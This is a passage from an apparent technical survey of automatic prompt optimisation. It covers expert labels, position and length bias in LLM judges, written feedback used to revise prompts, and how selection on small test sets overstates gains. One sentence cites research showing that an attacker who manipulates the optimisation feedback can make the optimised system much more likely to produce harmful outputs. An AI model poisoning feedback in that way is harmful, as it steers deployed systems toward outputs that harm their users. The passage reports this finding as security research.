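In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a study of tutoring transcripts, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from revising prompts without expert labels. They worked with two education experts who had sorted tutors' remarks into 30 categories, such as giving a hint or restating what a student said. The language models' prompt was a codebook that defined these categories.

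In a preliminary test on 586 remarks, models using the experts' first codebook matched the experts 55.0% of the time. He et al. then revised the codebook with adapted versions of SPO and APO, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to errors. They used labels that several models agreed on instead of expert labels. Accuracy fell to 48.7% with SPO and 51.2% with APO.

The main experiment used 4,032 other remarks. GPT-5.6 Sol revised the whole codebook using cases on which six models disagreed, and accuracy barely changed, going from 53.4% to 53.1%. The experts then labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained each choice, which took each expert just under three hours. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook using these labels and explanations, accuracy rose to 64.9%. The experts' own final codebook, which took six months, reached 57.8%.

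These results are consistent with PrefPO's if both depend on whether the judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A capable model can work through a logic puzzle or count the words in an essay, but it can't work out where two experts would draw the line between a hint and a prompt to correct a mistake, because their decision determines the correct label. A model that revises the codebook without the experts' labels may make the categories clearer but put the boundaries in the wrong place.

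He and colleagues also tested this ability more directly, using 336 remarks that the two experts had first labeled differently and later agreed on. For each remark, two copies of GPT-4o each started with one expert's original label and debated to try to reach agreement. Their final label matched the experts' agreed label in 52.1% of cases, counting the 38 debates that ended without agreement as wrong.

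A judge's accuracy on a task is only a rough guide to how well it can compare prompts for that task. On Disambiguation, GPT-5 answered 72% of questions correctly but couldn't identify the better prompt without known answers. On a BBH task about cause and effect, it scored slightly lower, at 70.6%, yet PrefPO got the same result with and without known answers. Measuring the judge's choices directly is safer. A user can label 50 pairs of outputs, each with exactly one correct output, and count how often the judge picks it. A judge guessing at random would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time.

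### Position bias

Judges often favour an output because of where it appears in their instructions. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles, reading each pair in both orders. Depending on the judge and layout, the verdict changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers that contain advertising, eight judges changed their verdicts 31% of the time on average. The rates can be higher for long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another.

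The same model can favour the first answer in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdicts depended on the order for 329 pairs of summaries, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. The layout may explain part of this difference. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first one if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. A correction measured with one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

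Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal position bias, because a biased judge can give the same answer each time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, and two of the most repeatable, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also the most biased towards answers in one position. Newer judges aren't necessarily less biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no overall bias, but GPT-5.4 had more than most of the older models.

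Position bias is most dangerous when a program always lists the current prompt first. A judge that favours the first position will then reject good revisions, and one that favours the second will accept bad ones. SPO and PDO avoid this by randomising the order, which turns the bias into noise. If the verdict depends only on position for a fraction $f$ of inputs, random order makes those verdicts random, and the better prompt's lead is multiplied by $1-f$. If $f = 0.5$, a lead of 65% to 35% becomes 57.5% to 42.5%.

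Judging each pair in both orders and dropping the verdicts that change removes the random verdicts caused by position, but takes twice as many calls. If the optimiser has plenty of inputs, it can instead use the extra calls to judge new inputs, presenting each pair in random order. When the two prompts are close in quality, a rough calculation suggests that judging both orders is better only if more than half of the verdicts depend on position. With few inputs, judging both orders provides more information from each input.

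Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and had it assess them on each criterion before giving a verdict. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between verdicts for the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%.

A statistical correction is possible too. The Bradley-Terry formula can include an extra term for the order:

$$P(\text{judge picks the first output})=\sigma\big(u(p)-u(p')+\beta\big)$$

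Here $p$ is the prompt behind the first output, $p'$ the prompt behind the second, and $\beta$ the judge's preference for the first position. A program can estimate $\beta$ along with the prompts' scores if the order varies between comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) corrects for order across several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to people's preferences.

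*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts often matter least for the final ranking, because they tend to occur when two outputs are close in quality. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also reports that position bias is strongest for close pairs. This is reassuring when ranking a mixed group of models, but an optimiser often compares a prompt with a slightly edited version of itself, so most of its judge's comparisons may be between close pairs.

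### Length, style and a model's own writing

In the news experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner. Zarei and colleagues then limited each summary to about a tenth of the article's length. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the requested word count, so a program counted the words and sent drafts back until they fit. The longer summary then won only 57% of the time. A prompt optimiser can enforce a length in the same way before the judge sees the outputs.

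Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in answers to general questions. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' original summaries. The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap. A longer summary covers more of the article, so a preference for it may be partly justified, while a longer answer to a simple question often adds nothing. Users can test for the bias on their own task by having the judge compare an answer with a padded version that contains the same information.

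The effect of style is harder to control. Wu and colleagues describe two prompts for Web of Lies, with accuracies of 85.2% and 100%. On a question that both answered correctly, the judge preferred the better prompt's output because its reasoning was more concise. This preference for concision happened to favour the more accurate prompt, but it might not on a task where careful answers need more steps.

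A judge may also prefer text it wrote itself. This matters less for comparing prompts than for comparing models, because the same task model usually writes all the outputs, and a general preference for that model's writing cancels out. It can still affect the result if one prompt leads the task model to write more like the judge. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b as both a summariser and a judge, and found no overall tendency for it to favour its own summaries more than the other judges did.

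### Reference answers, rubrics and stronger judges

Order swapping removes the effect of position, but it doesn't help a judge identify the right answer, as a reference answer can. In PrefPO's Disambiguation test, the judge picked the better prompt 54% of the time with 5 labelled examples, 76% with 15 and 90% with 50. But when answers are this short, a program can count the correct ones without a judge. Reference answers are more useful to a judge when outputs are free text, because the judge can recognise a correct answer in different words.

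A rubric helps if the judge can check its criteria by reading the output, as with the explicit requirements in IFEval-Hard. For more subjective criteria, the rubric has to convey what people mean by each grade. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed a way to improve such instructions with few labels, described in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*. They look for examples on which the judge is unsure, measured by how much its grade varies:

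$$U(x)=\text{Var}_{\text{temp}}(x)+\text{Var}_{\text{rephrase}}(x)$$

The first term is the variance of the grade when the judge answers with different amounts of randomness, and the second is the variance when the wording of the input changes. Their method also favours examples from different topics. People grade the chosen examples, a language model compares their grades with the judge's, and another language model call rewrites the judge's instructions.

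In their illustration, the original instructions are only to rate how likely a text is to contain hate speech. People give high scores to two statements that present stereotypes as opinions, and the revised instructions also cover implicit hate speech. The revised judges came closer to human grades than the baselines did on summaries and health-coaching conversations. A later section returns to Wahi's attempts to improve a judge by revising its instructions.

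Stronger models are better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct labels, Norman and colleagues measured 66.4% accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in PDO's main experiments, and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the two models scored 84.1% and 84.9%. Judges that match human preferences about equally often can therefore differ widely in how well they recognise correct answers.

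A stronger judge doesn't always lead to a better prompt. When Xiang and colleagues ran SPO on the task about following directions, the prompt chosen with GPT-4o-mini as the judge had an F1 score of 97.8, while the one chosen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a score of 95.0. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in both cases. The difference may be due to chance, since even a simple prompt scored about 90 on this task, which left little room for a better judge to help.

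The model that writes the revisions can matter more than the judge. With GPT-4o as both judge and reviser, PrefPO met every requirement in all 20 runs for 68.2% of the prompts in IFEval-Hard. Singhal and colleagues raised this to 74.3% by using GPT-5 as the judge, and to 79.7% by using it as the reviser instead. IFEval-Hard's requirements were explicit enough for GPT-4o to judge fairly well. On Geometric, where Llama 3.3 could barely recognise a correct answer, money was better spent on the judge. Wu and colleagues point out that the judge's cost ends with the search, so an expensive judge can select a prompt that a cheaper model then uses.

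## Written feedback as a signal for revising prompts

A score lets an optimiser choose between prompts but gives little help in writing the next one, so many optimisers also use written criticism. Suppose a prompt asks the task model to send each customer message to the right queue, and the model answers "billing department" instead of "payments". A score of 0 shows only that the answer was wrong. A *critic*, usually another call to a language model, can point out that the prompt never mentions a queue called "payments". A further call then rewrites the prompt to include the name.

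### Criticism as a gradient

When people train a neural network, they compute a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to prompts. A language model looks at a prompt's results on a small batch of examples and describes the prompt's flaws, and ProTeGi then edits the prompt to correct those flaws. Pryzant and colleagues call the description a *textual gradient*. ProTeGi keeps several prompts at once and concentrates its tests on the most promising, according to *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023).

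ProTeGi has no rule for a component that doesn't produce the final output, as *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) points out. TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the analogy to systems with several components. Suppose one model call writes a search query and a second answers a question from the results. TextGrad asks a language model how a different query could have improved the answer, and then how to change the query-writing prompt to get such a query.

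This imitates the chain rule, which carries the error back through a network layer by layer. With $p$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output and $L$ for the evaluation of that output, the analogy is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, implement it as three model calls:

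1. The first call reads the evaluation and suggests how to improve the output. This stands for $\partial L/\partial y$.
2. The second call reads those suggestions and proposes changes to the prompt. This stands for $\partial L/\partial p$.
3. The third call rewrites the prompt.

Revising a prompt from written feedback doesn't use a derivative, so the new prompt may well do worse than the old one. With a real gradient, a small enough step is certain to reduce the error.

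GEPA uses a single call instead of this chain. In the search example, the revising model would receive the query, the results and the answer together, and would have to identify which step went wrong.

### Feedback with wrong answers

If written feedback worked like a gradient, wrong answers in the feedback would push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), a hard version of Web of Lies, and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses made-up operators. Each run started from a simple prompt and went through ten rounds of revision, with feedback on three questions per round. They ran each version of the optimiser 30 times without a selection step, so every revision replaced the prompt, and five times with one. In the runs with selection, the optimiser wrote three revisions per round and accepted the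 best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 selection questions.

In some runs, the feedback presented a wrong answer as the correct one. The wrong answer was the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the true answer plus a random number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. The wrong answers did not significantly reduce performance on any task, with or without a selection step. Leaving the answers out significantly reduced performance only on Web of Lies, and only without a selection step.

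The structure of the feedback made little difference either. Without selection, a single call that rewrote the prompt directly from the evaluation did worse than the three-call chain on Web of Lies, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the other comparisons. In a longer test, Melcer and colleagues revised the prompt 100 times using the same 30 questions, which were paired with wrong answers. A network trained this way would eventually learn the wrong answers, but the prompts never led Claude to give them.

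Their explanation is that revisions mostly improve format and general method. A revision may tell the model to reason step by step or to keep its answer within the length limit, but it rarely uses anything specific to one question. In support of this, they found that accuracy still rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic when they asked Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any examples. Feedback gave better prompts than revising without examples on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, so the examples did contribute something.

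In one run, wrong feedback raised accuracy. The hard version of Web of Lies asks about three people at once, and "unknown" is sometimes correct. Claude had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. A critic that couldn't see the correct answer claimed that all three told the truth, although one person's status couldn't be determined. The revised prompt then falsely stated that these puzzles always have definite answers, but accuracy rose because Claude's "unknown" answers were usually wrong. When the feedback contained the true answers, the revisions typically gave sounder advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown", but Claude still often gave up early.

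These tests could easily have missed a real loss. With 30 runs per version, they had a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The tests with a selection step had only five runs per version and a 12% chance of detecting the same loss, so their results provide very little evidence. The experiment also covers only one task model and three tasks.

### Proposing and selecting

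The runs without a selection step had nothing like GEPA's minibatch test to remove bad revisions. The wrong answers probably still did little harm in those runs because the revising model hardly used them.

A prompt's selection score depends on every listed answer in the selection set. If the answer listed for each GPQA question is the option after the correct one, a prompt that always leads to the correct answer scores 0. Melcer and colleagues compared right and wrong selection answers in runs where the feedback was already wrong. The only significant result in 12 comparisons was that wrong selection answers lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic with the three-call chain. This test was exploratory, with five runs per version. If wrong selection answers had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant drop in accuracy.

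Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, separated writing from selecting in another way. They used Qwen3.5-9B both to do the tasks and to revise the prompts, and measured the average gain on held-out questions from five datasets. In three of their versions, the reviser worked as follows:

| What the reviser saw | How drafts reached the selection set | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
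| Current prompt and task description only | The first draft went straight there | 1.4 points |
| Current prompt and task description only | The best of five drafts, if it beat its parent on three examples | 4.5 points |
| A random sample of examples as well | The best of five drafts, if it beat its parent on three examples | 3.6 points |

Testing several drafts helped more than showing the reviser examples. Zhou and Cheng ran each version only once per dataset, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

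In a follow-up on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues also found that choosing from five revisions per round significantly improved the final prompt compared with no selection, but testing a single revision before accepting it did not.

Prompt optimisation can tolerate random errors in feedback but is vulnerable to sabotage. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who manipulates the feedback can make the optimised system much more likely to produce harmful outputs.

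### When the feedback contains facts the model needs

Claude could attempt all three of Melcer and colleagues' tasks from a one-line prompt. Other tasks depend on facts that the task model can't work out, such as the names of a company's queues. Yang and Zhan Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, compared the two kinds of task using GPT-4.1 mini, with ten runs per version and up to seven revisions per run. Some versions gave the reviser no feedback, and others showed it four failed examples with the expected answers. The table gives the average held-out accuracy:

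| Task | No feedback | Four failures, always revising the original prompt | Four failures, revising the best prompt so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending messages to six queues with unstated names | 0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Answering customers under unstated company policies | 5.6% | 29.4% | 98.1% |
| Naming data types with unstated labels | 27.9% | 40.8% | 91.7% |
| Converting dates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
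| Drawing conclusions from sentences with negation | 89.7% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

Feedback was essential on the first three tasks and made almost no difference on the last two. Revising the best prompt so far also helped on the first three, because once a revision solves some of the four failures shown to the reviser, other failures can take their place. A reviser that always starts from the original prompt is shown the same four every time. Yang and Zhan Shi designed the first three tasks by leaving facts out of the starting prompt, so these gains are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use.

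The reviser also has to copy the facts from the feedback into the prompt. Accuracy was 37.2% on a set of bank customers' questions with 12 unstated labels. Adding one sentence that told the reviser to copy task-specific facts raised it to 85.6%. GEPA, whose own instructions include a similar request, reached 66.4%. But on a translation task whose labels were already in the prompt, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2%.

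Leaving out the expected answers can greatly reduce accuracy on such tasks. For the customer replies, Yang and Zhan Shi also tried having a language model summarise all the failures. Most of the summaries omitted the expected content of the reply, and accuracy was 51.9%. Requiring the summaries to include it raised accuracy to 86.9%.

Wrong answers would probably do more harm here than in Melcer and colleagues' experiment. If the feedback gave "logistics" as the queue for billing questions, a reviser that follows instructions would copy the mistake into the prompt. Yang and Zhan Shi didn't test this. A selection step with correct answers could reject the revision, but if its answers came from the same faulty source as those in the feedback, the optimiser would keep it.

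The same pattern appears when a program writes the feedback. Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, built a scorer for structured outputs, such as lists of people and the links between them. It compares each output with a reference and lists the corrections that would raise the score most. Drchal ran GEPA with the same score, with and without these corrections. With the larger of two task models, the results on a scale from 0 to 1 included:

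- On extracting relations from scientific text, the corrections raised the held-out score from 0.28 to 0.45.
- On organisation charts that used arbitrary codes, they raised it from 0.62 to 0.96.
- On putting the sentences of a story in order, it was 0.87 either way.

The reviser can learn what a code stands for from a correction, but not from a numeric score. On the scientific texts, showing one correction gave most of the gain, while harder tasks needed five to ten. Drchal also tried giving the reviser the complete reference answer. This usually did little better than five corrections, and on one of the tasks with codes, the results varied much more between runs.

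### Feedback on separate aspects of quality

Detailed feedback can also help when it contains no hidden facts. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that writes reports with citations. The feedback covered whether each link existed, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Prompts revised with this feedback raised the held-out score by 0.075, from 0.682. When the reviser received only one combined number, the score fell by 0.021. Each figure is the average of only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

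The prompts from Lumer and colleagues' main experiment fit Melcer and colleagues' explanation. Nearly half of the best prompt was training questions with their answers, some of them wrong. If these had helped, the prompt should have done especially well on the training questions, but it raised the score about as much on new topics (by 0.079) as on those questions (by 0.090). Lumer and colleagues then removed the answers and kept only the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 held-out tasks, the rules alone gave 57% of the full prompt's gain, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

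### Choosing which outputs the reviser sees

Failed examples seem to be more useful than correct ones for revising prompts. In *STEVE* (2026), one round of revision based on failed examples raised accuracy, and one based on correct examples lowered it. However, accuracy began to fall after several rounds using only hard examples. Zhou and Cheng's results are less clear. Showing only failures gave an average gain of 8.0 points, the highest of their nine versions, but most of it came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 when the reviser saw no examples and the optimiser tested five drafts.

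Summaries can remove details needed for revision. *MoMHa* (2026) describes an optimiser that revises the whole program around a model, including its prompts. On a text-classification task, it reached 41.0% accuracy when given only scores, 34.9% with scores and written summaries, and 57.0% with full transcripts. The transcripts probably helped more because they showed which of several model calls had failed, which the summaries often didn't. Without that information, an optimiser may rewrite parts of the program that were working.

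## How selection on small test sets overstates the winner

Good feedback gives an optimiser better prompts to choose from, but the choice still depends on scores from a limited number of examples. Suppose ten prompts are each right on 70% of all possible questions, and an optimiser tests them on 16. If their errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one prompt gets 14 or more right (87.5% or higher). A user who knows the old prompt is also right 70% of the time would then see an apparent gain of at least 17.5 percentage points, even though the new prompt is no better.

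This upward bias in the score of the selected prompt is the *winner's curse*.

### A formula for the bias

Hu and Tang model one round of a search. A language model writes $K$ revisions of the incumbent, and the optimiser scores them all on the same $n$ examples. The size of the winner's curse depends on three quantities:

- The *proposal spread* $s$ is the standard deviation of the revisions' true accuracies. It is small when the revisions are about equally good.
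- The *noise* $e$ is the standard deviation of the error in one revision's measured accuracy. If each example contributes a variance of $v$, then $e=\sqrt{v/n}$.
- The factor $\kappa$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four revisions and 1.77 for 16.

Assume that the true accuracies and the errors follow normal distributions and are independent. The measured accuracies then have a spread of

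$$\sigma=\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

and the highest of them lies $\sigma\kappa$ above the average revision. Only part of this lead is real. The covariance between true and measured accuracy is $s^2$, so each point of measured lead corresponds on average to

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

points of true lead. This ratio is the *reliability* of the scores. The winner's true lead is therefore $h^2\sigma\kappa$, and the rest is overstatement:

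$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa$$

The same reasoning comes from animal breeding, where it predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

As an example, take four revisions with a proposal spread of 2 points and a noise variance of 0.05 per example:

| | 16 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise $e$ | 5.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Combined spread $\sigma$ | 5.9 points | 2.4 points |
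| Reliability $h^2$ | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Winner's measured lead over the average revision | 6.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Winner's true lead | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Overstatement | 5.4 points | 0.8 points |

Writing more revisions increases both the true lead and the overstatement. With 16 revisions and 16 examples, the true lead rises from 0.7 to 1.2 points and the overstatement from 5.4 to 9.3 points.

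These leads are measured against the average revision, which may be worse than the incumbent. If the average revision is 3 points worse, the revision that scores best of four on 16 examples will look 3.1 points better than the incumbent on average, while its true accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

An optimiser that accepts only revisions that score higher than the current prompt adds a further bias. Suppose a revision is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the standard error of the comparison is also 5 points. The revision will score higher about 16% of the time. When it does, the comparison overestimates the revision by an average of 7.6 points, so the recorded gain averages 2.6 points even though the change made the prompt 5 points worse.

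### Comparing prompts on the same examples

An optimiser can reduce the noise in comparisons between prompts by testing them on the same examples. An example that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If exactly one of the two prompts is right on a share $q$ of the examples, and their true accuracies differ by $\Delta$, the per-example difference in score has variance $q-\Delta^2$.

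If two prompts are both 70% accurate and the optimiser tests each on a separate set of 64 examples, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 8.1 points. If it tests both on the same 64 examples, and one prompt is right where the other is wrong on 10% of them, the standard error is 4.0 points. Reaching that precision with separate sets would take about four times as many examples per prompt. In Hu and Tang's runs, the per-example variance of the difference between a revision and the incumbent was about 0.03 to 0.2.

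All the revisions in a round are compared with the same incumbent, so any error in its score shifts every comparison equally. If the incumbent gets two more of 16 examples right than its true accuracy predicts, every revision looks 12.5 points worse. This can decide whether any revision replaces the incumbent, but it doesn't affect which revision scores best. The formula's $e$ therefore covers only a revision's own error. The value of 0.05 in the example corresponds to revisions that disagree with each other on about 10% of examples, with half of the resulting variance attributed to each.

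### How well the formula fits

Hu and Tang tested the formula on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving math problems (GSM8K). In some runs, they scored every revision on 600 held-out examples. They then repeatedly split those examples into a small selection set and a test set, used the selection set to choose each round's best revision, and measured its lead again on the test set.

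With 16 selection examples, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the task and model. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 examples, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. Some of the error arose because the formula assumes that the revisions' effects are normally distributed, but a few revisions were disastrous. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 3.4 points.

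In these runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of revisions were better than the incumbent, and the average revision lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Because most candidates are no improvement, a noisy score will let some harmful ones through.

The formula can also predict the overstatement of the first accepted revision in an ordinary loop, if the average and spread of the revisions' effects are known from earlier runs. For revisions accepted in the first round, the overstatement averaged 9.1 points with 16 examples, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 examples, against a predicted 3.8. The predictions were less accurate for single settings. On Banking77 with 16 examples, the overstatement averaged 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0, though that average includes only four accepted revisions.

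### Reusing the same examples for many rounds

The formula assumes fresh examples in each round, but optimisers usually reuse one selection set for the whole search. After the first acceptance, the incumbent has won partly by luck on those examples, so its score stays inflated in later rounds.

Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% got 12 of the 16 examples right, or 75%. A revision with a true accuracy of 65% has to get at least 13 right to replace it. If the revision's score is independent of the incumbent's, it has about a 13% chance of doing so, even though it is the better prompt. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*.

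The results are consistent with this. When a revision replaced an incumbent that the loop had already selected on the same 16 examples, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, about half the 9.7 points that the model gives for fresh examples. The errors still accumulated over successive rounds. The incumbent's gain over the starting prompt was overstated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 examples, this overstatement rose from 0 to 1.7 points.

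It is less clear whether lock-in makes loops miss real improvements. In the later rounds, 14% of revisions scored up to 1.8 points higher on held-out examples, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But an advantage that small is within one standard error of zero, even with 600 held-out examples. Drawing a new selection set every round would prevent lock-in. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the final prompt was no better, but they ran it only three times.

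Reuse causes another problem if the reviser sees failures from the selection set, because the reviser can then write rules that fit those examples. Hu and Tang's first runs had this flaw, but their main study drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 examples.

### Inflation over whole searches

For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before running it. Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction and ran for 20 rounds with four revisions per round. They repeated each condition eight times with Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how far the final selection score was above held-out accuracy, and how much held-out accuracy had improved since the start, in points:

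| Task and model size | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Selection scores overstated the winning prompt's accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to better prompts on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K could be due to chance. On Banking77 with 16 examples, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set can lead to a better prompt only if the reviser writes some good ones, and on Banking77 the 1.5B model rarely did.

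Most users start from a better prompt than "Classify the question." Hu and Tang therefore ran further loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. On TREC with 16 examples, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 examples, the average reported gain was 6.0 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6. These averages cover eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the results of the first four, so they are weaker evidence than the main study. They still suggest that a small selection set is riskiest for a prompt that somebody has already tuned, because less real improvement is left to find and the noise is just as large.

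### Reported and real gains in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA. They ran it five times per condition, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B writing the revisions. After 1,000 evaluations, each of which scores one prompt on one example, the average gains in points were:

| Task | Reported, 16 examples | Held-out, 16 examples | Reported, 256 examples | Held-out, 256 examples |
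|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 examples, about half of the reported gain on TREC and almost none of the reported gain on Banking77 appeared on held-out data. When GEPA started from prompts produced by an earlier GEPA run, the reported gains with 16 examples were 25.0 points on both tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

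The formula, with $K$ set to the number of prompts in the pool, underestimated these errors. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA creates new prompts by revising ones that did well on the selection set, so its pool isn't a random collection of revisions.

MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of selection because it writes its instructions before the search. In these experiments, it chose from nearly the same pool of 16 instructions regardless of the selection set's size. On TREC, the prompts it chose with 256 examples gained 11.4 points on held-out data, compared with 5.8 for those chosen with 16. The larger set did better in all five runs but required 16 times as much evaluation. On Banking77 with 16 examples, MIPROv2 reported a 5-point gain for prompts that were actually 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt.

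Sixteen examples marked right or wrong allow only 17 different scores, so ties are common. In three of the ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 examples, six to nine prompts tied for first. MIPROv2 kept the one it had tested first, which was the starting prompt.

These runs also show why it matters to measure overstatement of the gain as well as inflation of the final score. On TREC with 16 examples, the final prompts' selection scores averaged only 0.2 points above their held-out accuracy, but the gain was overstated by 5.5 points because the starting prompt's selection score was too low on average. Depending on the run, that score was anywhere from 30 points below the starting prompt's held-out accuracy to 7 points above it.

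### When a small selection set costs little

In the GEPA results, the held-out gains were almost the same with 16 and 256 examples, partly because testing a prompt on fewer examples leaves more of the budget for writing new prompts. After 1,000 evaluations, the runs with 256 examples had found only three candidates and made a tenth as many revision requests as the runs with 16.

Hu and Tang then compared longer runs of 2,250 evaluations. With 16 examples, GEPA's pool contained 91 prompts. The reported gain had grown to 45.0 points, but the held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points. With 256 examples, the pool contained 9 prompts and the held-out gain was 19.0 points.

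The formula helps explain this. Suppose an optimiser can afford 1,024 evaluations, again with a proposal spread of 2 points and a noise variance of 0.05 per example:

| Prompts tested | Examples per prompt | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 1.6 points | 12.3 points |
| 16 | 64 | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 256 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

The true lead is similar in all three cases because having more prompts to choose from offsets the noisier scores, but the overstatement is 15 times as large in the first row as in the last. Selecting on a small test set can therefore yield a good prompt while greatly overstating how good it is.

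The calculation leaves out the model calls used to write the prompts. At 2,250 evaluations, GEPA called the revising model about 107 times when it used 16 examples and at most 10 times when it used 256. With five runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of a few points in held-out accuracy.

Selection errors also do little harm when the candidates are about equally good. Marchenko and Somov tested this in 12 runs of four optimisers on detecting toxic comments in six languages. For each run, they used 1,000 test examples to compare the prompt the optimiser returned with the other candidates it had considered. They measured accuracy in the language where it was lowest.

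The best candidate on those examples beat the returned prompt by an average of 2.1 points. But this comparison is also subject to the winner's curse, because it uses the same data to pick the best candidate and measure its lead. Marchenko and Somov therefore picked the best candidate on one half of the examples and measured its lead on the other. Over 200 random splits, the average lead was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.1. The candidates were practically equivalent, so the optimisers lost almost nothing by choosing the wrong one.

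This comparison left out 40 of the 138 candidates, mostly because their outputs were too often unreadable. The optimisers had also rejected such prompts, so selection still helped by removing broken prompts. The result also covers only one dataset and one task model. On TREC, the prompt that GEPA returned with 16 examples was 4.9 points worse on held-out data than the best of the 12 that Hu and Tang scored. They picked that best prompt on the same 600 examples, so part of the gap is luck, but the gap still suggests that selection matters more on some tasks than others.

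### Choosing the best of many finished prompts

A test set that played no part in the search can still produce a winner's curse if somebody uses it to compare many finished prompts and reports only the best. Marchenko and Somov calculated how large a gain to expect from chance in this situation. Their 36 prompts for CivilComments were scored by balanced accuracy on the worst of eight groups of comments, defined by the identity that each comment mentioned. The calculation works as follows:

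1. Draw a random sample of the test examples, with replacement, and compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on it.
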